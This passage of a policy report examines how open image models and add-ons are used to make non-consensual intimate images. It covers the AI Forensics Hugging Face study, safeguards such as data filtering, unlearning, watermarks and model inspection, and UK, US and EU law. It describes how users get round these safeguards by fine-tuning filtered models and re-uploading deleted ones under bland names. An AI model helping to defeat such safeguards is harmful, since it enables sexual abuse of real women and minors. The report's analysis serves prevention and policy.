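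To see what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what users submitted but returned only an error message. In a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified the submissions, and people checked a subset.

- 73% of the submissions were sexual, or about 790.
- Of the sexual ones, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.
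- 6.7% of the sexual ones, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of all submissions involved a recognisable person.

Bouchaud and Semenzin go too far in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. People who want an ordinary edit can get one from a mainstream chatbot, so an unknown Space may disproportionately attract people whom the chatbots refuse. Users who got an error may also have reworded their request and tried again, and each attempt would count as another submission. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. The result is good evidence that many people try to use these Spaces to undress women, but the exact share may not hold for other Spaces.

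These findings don't update the Oxford count, because AI Forensics tested general tools that aren't built to imitate a particular person. The top 100 Civitai variants in the Oxford study mostly depict well-known women, while almost all the people in the AI Forensics submissions were unknown to the public. A ban on likeness models doesn't protect people targeted with general tools, because the user supplies the likeness.

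### How Hugging Face and governments responded

AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July 2026, and included some of the company's feedback. Two days later Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to the company's chief executive. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she cited Hugging Face's statements to the magazine WIRED. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on it. It had also said that it was not technically possible to filter instructions or scan outputs across the whole platform.

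Hassan asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried either measure and, if not, what had prevented it. She also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to produce NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify it. She set a deadline of 20 August. If Hugging Face answered, it does not seem to have made the answer public.

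The company's technical argument has some force. Each Space is a separate program written by its author, so Hugging Face may have no single point at which it could inspect every instruction and picture. But it can find out which Spaces will undress people without one. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those able to produce NCII, which the organisation takes as proof that automatic detection is feasible. The prototype does not show that Hugging Face could filter every request, which is the claim the company had disputed.

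Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service that handles reports of illegal online content. Loupia (2026) reported the referrals on 30 July in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

Doubts about Hugging Face's enforcement also extended beyond sexual images. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* about models on the platform that could help with cyberattacks, and argued that the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face made it more pressing to ask how the platform follows its own content policy.

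## Which controls on open image models could work

Controls on open image models can apply at five points: when a developer trains the base model, when someone makes and uploads a variant, when a platform hosts it, when a user generates a picture with it, and when the picture circulates. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps a wider set of 11 kinds of technology, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. The paper argues that removing one image, model or app at a time achieves little because another soon replaces it. The map helps to find gaps in the law, but it doesn't measure which intervention works best. The paper also misreports the Oxford study by describing most of the 35,000 variants as sexual.

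### What the developer of a base model can do

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers remove more sexual material from their training data, build in stronger filters and watermark what their models produce. The researchers expect users' own fine-tuning to limit how well these measures work.

The best real-world test of data filtering is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stability AI trained the first version on web data that contained a good deal of pornography, but filtered out adult content for 2.0, which it released in November 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared what Civitai users had made with each generation. Searches for three sexual terms found more than 179,000 pictures made with the 1.x models and 128 made with the 2.x models. Users had also made 37,075 sexual variants of the 1.x models and 186 of the 2.x models.

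Most of that gap exists because 2.x was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios in the paper imply that 1.x also had about 80 times as many non-sexual variants. The share of variants that were sexual is a better measure of the filter's effect, and it was about a third for 1.x and a sixth for 2.x. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content, and another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. The filter seems to have worked, but frustrated users could keep using 1.x. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so filtering will probably achieve most in a model that is clearly better than its unfiltered rivals.

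Users can also teach a filtered model what the developer left out. Kamachee and colleagues accept this but point out that it takes extra work. Very few people may need to do that work, however, because one person can train a sexual add-on and upload it for everyone else. "Unlearning", which suppresses an ability after training, has a similar weakness, since further training often brings the ability back. A newer method by Abdalla and colleagues, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual pictures while leaving the model able to learn from harmless ones. Since someone can teach a model a face from harmless photographs, this method would do little to stop people making likenesses.

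Kamachee and colleagues fear that video models are repeating the history of image models. They counted search results on Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models for the ten families of open video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the results in sexual Reddit forums, compared with 40% in general forums. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos, but it was also the most popular model for other videos, with 91%. The counts are only a rough guide to NCII because they cover all sexual content, including videos of people who don't exist.

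This concentration gives a few companies a lot of influence over what people can easily make. Alibaba reported filtering sexual material from Wan's training data but gave almost no details, and Wan's popularity suggests that the filter was weak. None of the ten developers reported testing what their model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm, which is the most relevant test for an open model. Kamachee and colleagues also recommend that developers release a model in stages, first running it on their own servers and watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only later. They acknowledge that this is harder for small developers and academics than for large companies.

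Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models can help even while unprotected models remain available, because small obstacles put off casual users and many of the people who make NCII are minors. They cite research in which legal sales rose by 11–14% after search engines removed links to pirated copies. The comparison is loose because, unlike pirates, people who want NCII have no legal alternative. But the general point is persuasive, since a teenager acting on impulse may well give up if the first tool blocks the request.

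A watermark is a signal in a picture that shows it came from an AI model, and it could help investigators trace the base model behind an abusive image. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms could require watermarking in every model they host. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic images, and those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). However, people who download a model may be able to remove its watermark. A fake nude picture can also humiliate the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

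### What hosting platforms can do

Hawkins and colleagues recommend that platforms ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. The person depicted would then no longer have to find the model and ask for its removal, and people could still share models of themselves. But checks would be slow, and platforms might have to store identity documents. An uploader could also avoid the checks by giving the file a bland name, as the archivists did on Hugging Face.

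"Deepfakes on Demand" also suggests banning the small group who make most of the models, but that group may not be very small. The busier half of Civitai's uploaders, 1,407 accounts, posted about 96% of the "Celebrity" models. The paper doesn't give the full distribution, but removing half the total would take at least 18 bans, since no account posted more than 975 models. It could take as many as about 700 if every account in the busier half except the top one had posted equally. Banning the top account alone would remove less than 3%.

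Some models would also come back, since at least a tenth of those that Civitai deleted in 2025 were on Hugging Face within two months. If a platform banned all 1,407 accounts and deleted their models, and a tenth returned elsewhere, about 86% of the original total would stay off hosting platforms. The figure would probably be lower, because a tenth is a minimum and people can open new accounts. Still, banning the busiest uploaders would at least slow the supply of new models.

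Platforms can screen files as well as accounts. Exact copies are easy to find because they share a digital fingerprint, which 404 Media used to identify the re-uploaded models. But altering a file changes its fingerprint, and a newly trained model won't match any known fingerprint. Searching for keywords is even less reliable. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive models and found more than 26,000 results, but they caution that such a word in a model's name doesn't clearly show the model's purpose.

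A moderator could test a suspicious model by running it, but if it produces child sexual abuse material, that could itself be a crime. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a University of Bristol proposal, looks for ways to inspect a model without generating an image. It combines four techniques, including inspecting the model's parameters directly and classifying its "trajectory", the series of steps by which it turns noise into a picture. The techniques also have to allow for uploaders who disguise the words that trigger harmful output.

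Budd and colleagues call their framework promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so nobody yet knows how often it would miss a harmful model or flag a harmless one. It would also be of limited use against models that imitate real people, because it is designed to detect models fine-tuned on inappropriate images, and a LoRA of an actress may have been trained entirely on ordinary photographs.

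### What the law covers

A law on NCII can target the image, the act of making it or the tool for making it. A law on the image usually applies once somebody shares it. A law on making the image applies even if the maker shows it to nobody, although the police are then unlikely to find out. A law on the tool can apply before any image exists, but a court has to decide what the tool is for.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach a LoRA of a real person? | Does it reach the hosting platform? |
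|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (images) | In force; removal duty since May 2026 | No | Only for images on the platform |
| UK sharing offence (images) | In force since January 2024 | No | Not for hosting the file |
| UK creation offence (making) | In force since early 2026 | No, but it covers someone who makes an intimate image with one | Not for hosting the file |
| UK tool offence | In force since 29 June 2026 | Yes, if its apparent purpose is intimate images | Yes, if it knows and does not act promptly |
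| EU ban (AI systems) | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Doubtful for the file alone | Doubtful |

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. The person depicted could use it to have a nude sample picture removed from a model's page, but probably not the model itself, because a model isn't an image. State laws do little to fill this gap. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them from 44 states and found only five that explicitly address technology providers or platforms.

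Those few laws also differ in approach. Tennessee makes it an offence to possess, distribute or produce software designed to create the prohibited material, even if nobody has used it. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. This could include the developer of a base model. Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 against services that undress people in pictures, but Ding and colleagues interpret it as not covering the underlying models.

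The law in England and Wales now covers sharing intimate images without consent, making them, and the tools used to make them. The sharing offence was created by the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, and took effect in January 2024. The Oxford press release wrongly dates it to April 2023. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government brought that offence into force only after the controversy over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

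The tool offence in section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is the most relevant to the Oxford study. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images, and the maximum sentence is three years. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", and a generator can be something that merely facilitates creating such images. A LoRA therefore seems to qualify, even though it only works with a base model.

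Purpose is harder to establish. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the uploader made or supplied the file to create intimate images. A LoRA with an explicit filename would probably meet this test. A LoRA of an actress with clothed samples and no sexual description might not, and most models in the Oxford count have no sexual tag. An uploader also has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the file without the depicted person's consent. Simply downloading or keeping a LoRA is not an offence under this section.

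A hosting platform is protected from prosecution if it didn't know that a user's file was such a generator and removed it promptly on finding out. This gives platforms little reason to search for such files, but more reason to act on reports. If a journalist sent Hugging Face a list of explicit models today, as Transformer did in 2025, the company could lose that protection by leaving the models up. Prosecuting it might still be difficult. The offence extends to UK nationals and companies acting abroad, but Hugging Face and Civitai are American.

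Parliament set stricter rules for tools that make child abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers possession as well as making and supply, with a maximum sentence of five years. Someone who downloaded such a LoRA could be guilty without making any images, unless they could prove a defence, such as having had no cause to suspect what it was. Taking reasonable steps to prevent misuse is not a defence, presumably because there is no consensual version of these images to protect. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), expected the Act to take effect on 29 June, but the official legislation website marks section 72 as prospective, so this offence may not be in force yet.

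The EU ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such images, or if its design or training makes them reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks adequate technical safeguards. The ban can therefore apply to general image editors, such as the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics tested, as well as to apps sold for undressing people.

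The AI Act's ban fits a LoRA less well, because the Act treats a model as one component of an AI system and a LoRA isn't even a complete model. A Space that loads a LoRA and lets visitors make pictures is a clearer case. The platform's position is uncertain because the ban applies to whoever puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and that may be the Space's author. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses it at home to make a nude image of a classmate is left to national criminal law. Courts have not yet had time to settle these questions.

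### Removing images after someone has made them

Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, argues that laws based on reporting and removal come too late for images that people make with downloaded tools. For this policy brief, Shultz searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU. The search linked 138 women (one in 14) and nine men (one in 500) to deepfake pornography. Members in countries with laws on deepfakes were no less exposed. More than a month after the authorities seized one large site, 47 of its records still appeared in Google results.

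The argument about downloaded tools is sound, but these data can't support it, because a search of public websites won't find pictures that never left someone's computer. The comparison between countries is also weak, since a national law has little power over a website run from abroad. Shultz also reports some evidence for removal, which can limit how many people see a picture even though it can't stop someone from making it. Shortly before publication, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight of the sites, which ended the exposure of 19 members.

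### The case against removing everything

A blanket rule such as Civitai's 2025 ban is easier to enforce because moderators don't have to judge consent or purpose. But it removes models people made of themselves, satire of politicians and fan art based on actors. Models made with consent were probably rare. Satire and fan art may have been more common, but nobody has counted them.

Restricting open models in general would have far greater downsides. Kamachee and colleagues want stronger safeguards, but they also value open models because these models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outside researchers study safety. They think developers and platforms can reduce NCII substantially without a ban on powerful open models. Closed models aren't necessarily safe either. Grok runs on xAI's own servers, and at its peak in January 2026 it produced 7,751 sexualised images in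 an hour.

There is also a good objection to letting payment companies set the rules. They have shown they can make a platform act quickly, and in 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states asked them to cut off people who sell tools for making NCII. But the public didn't elect them, and users who lose lawful work have no obvious way to appeal. A criminal law is slower, but Parliament can debate it and an uploader can challenge a charge in court.
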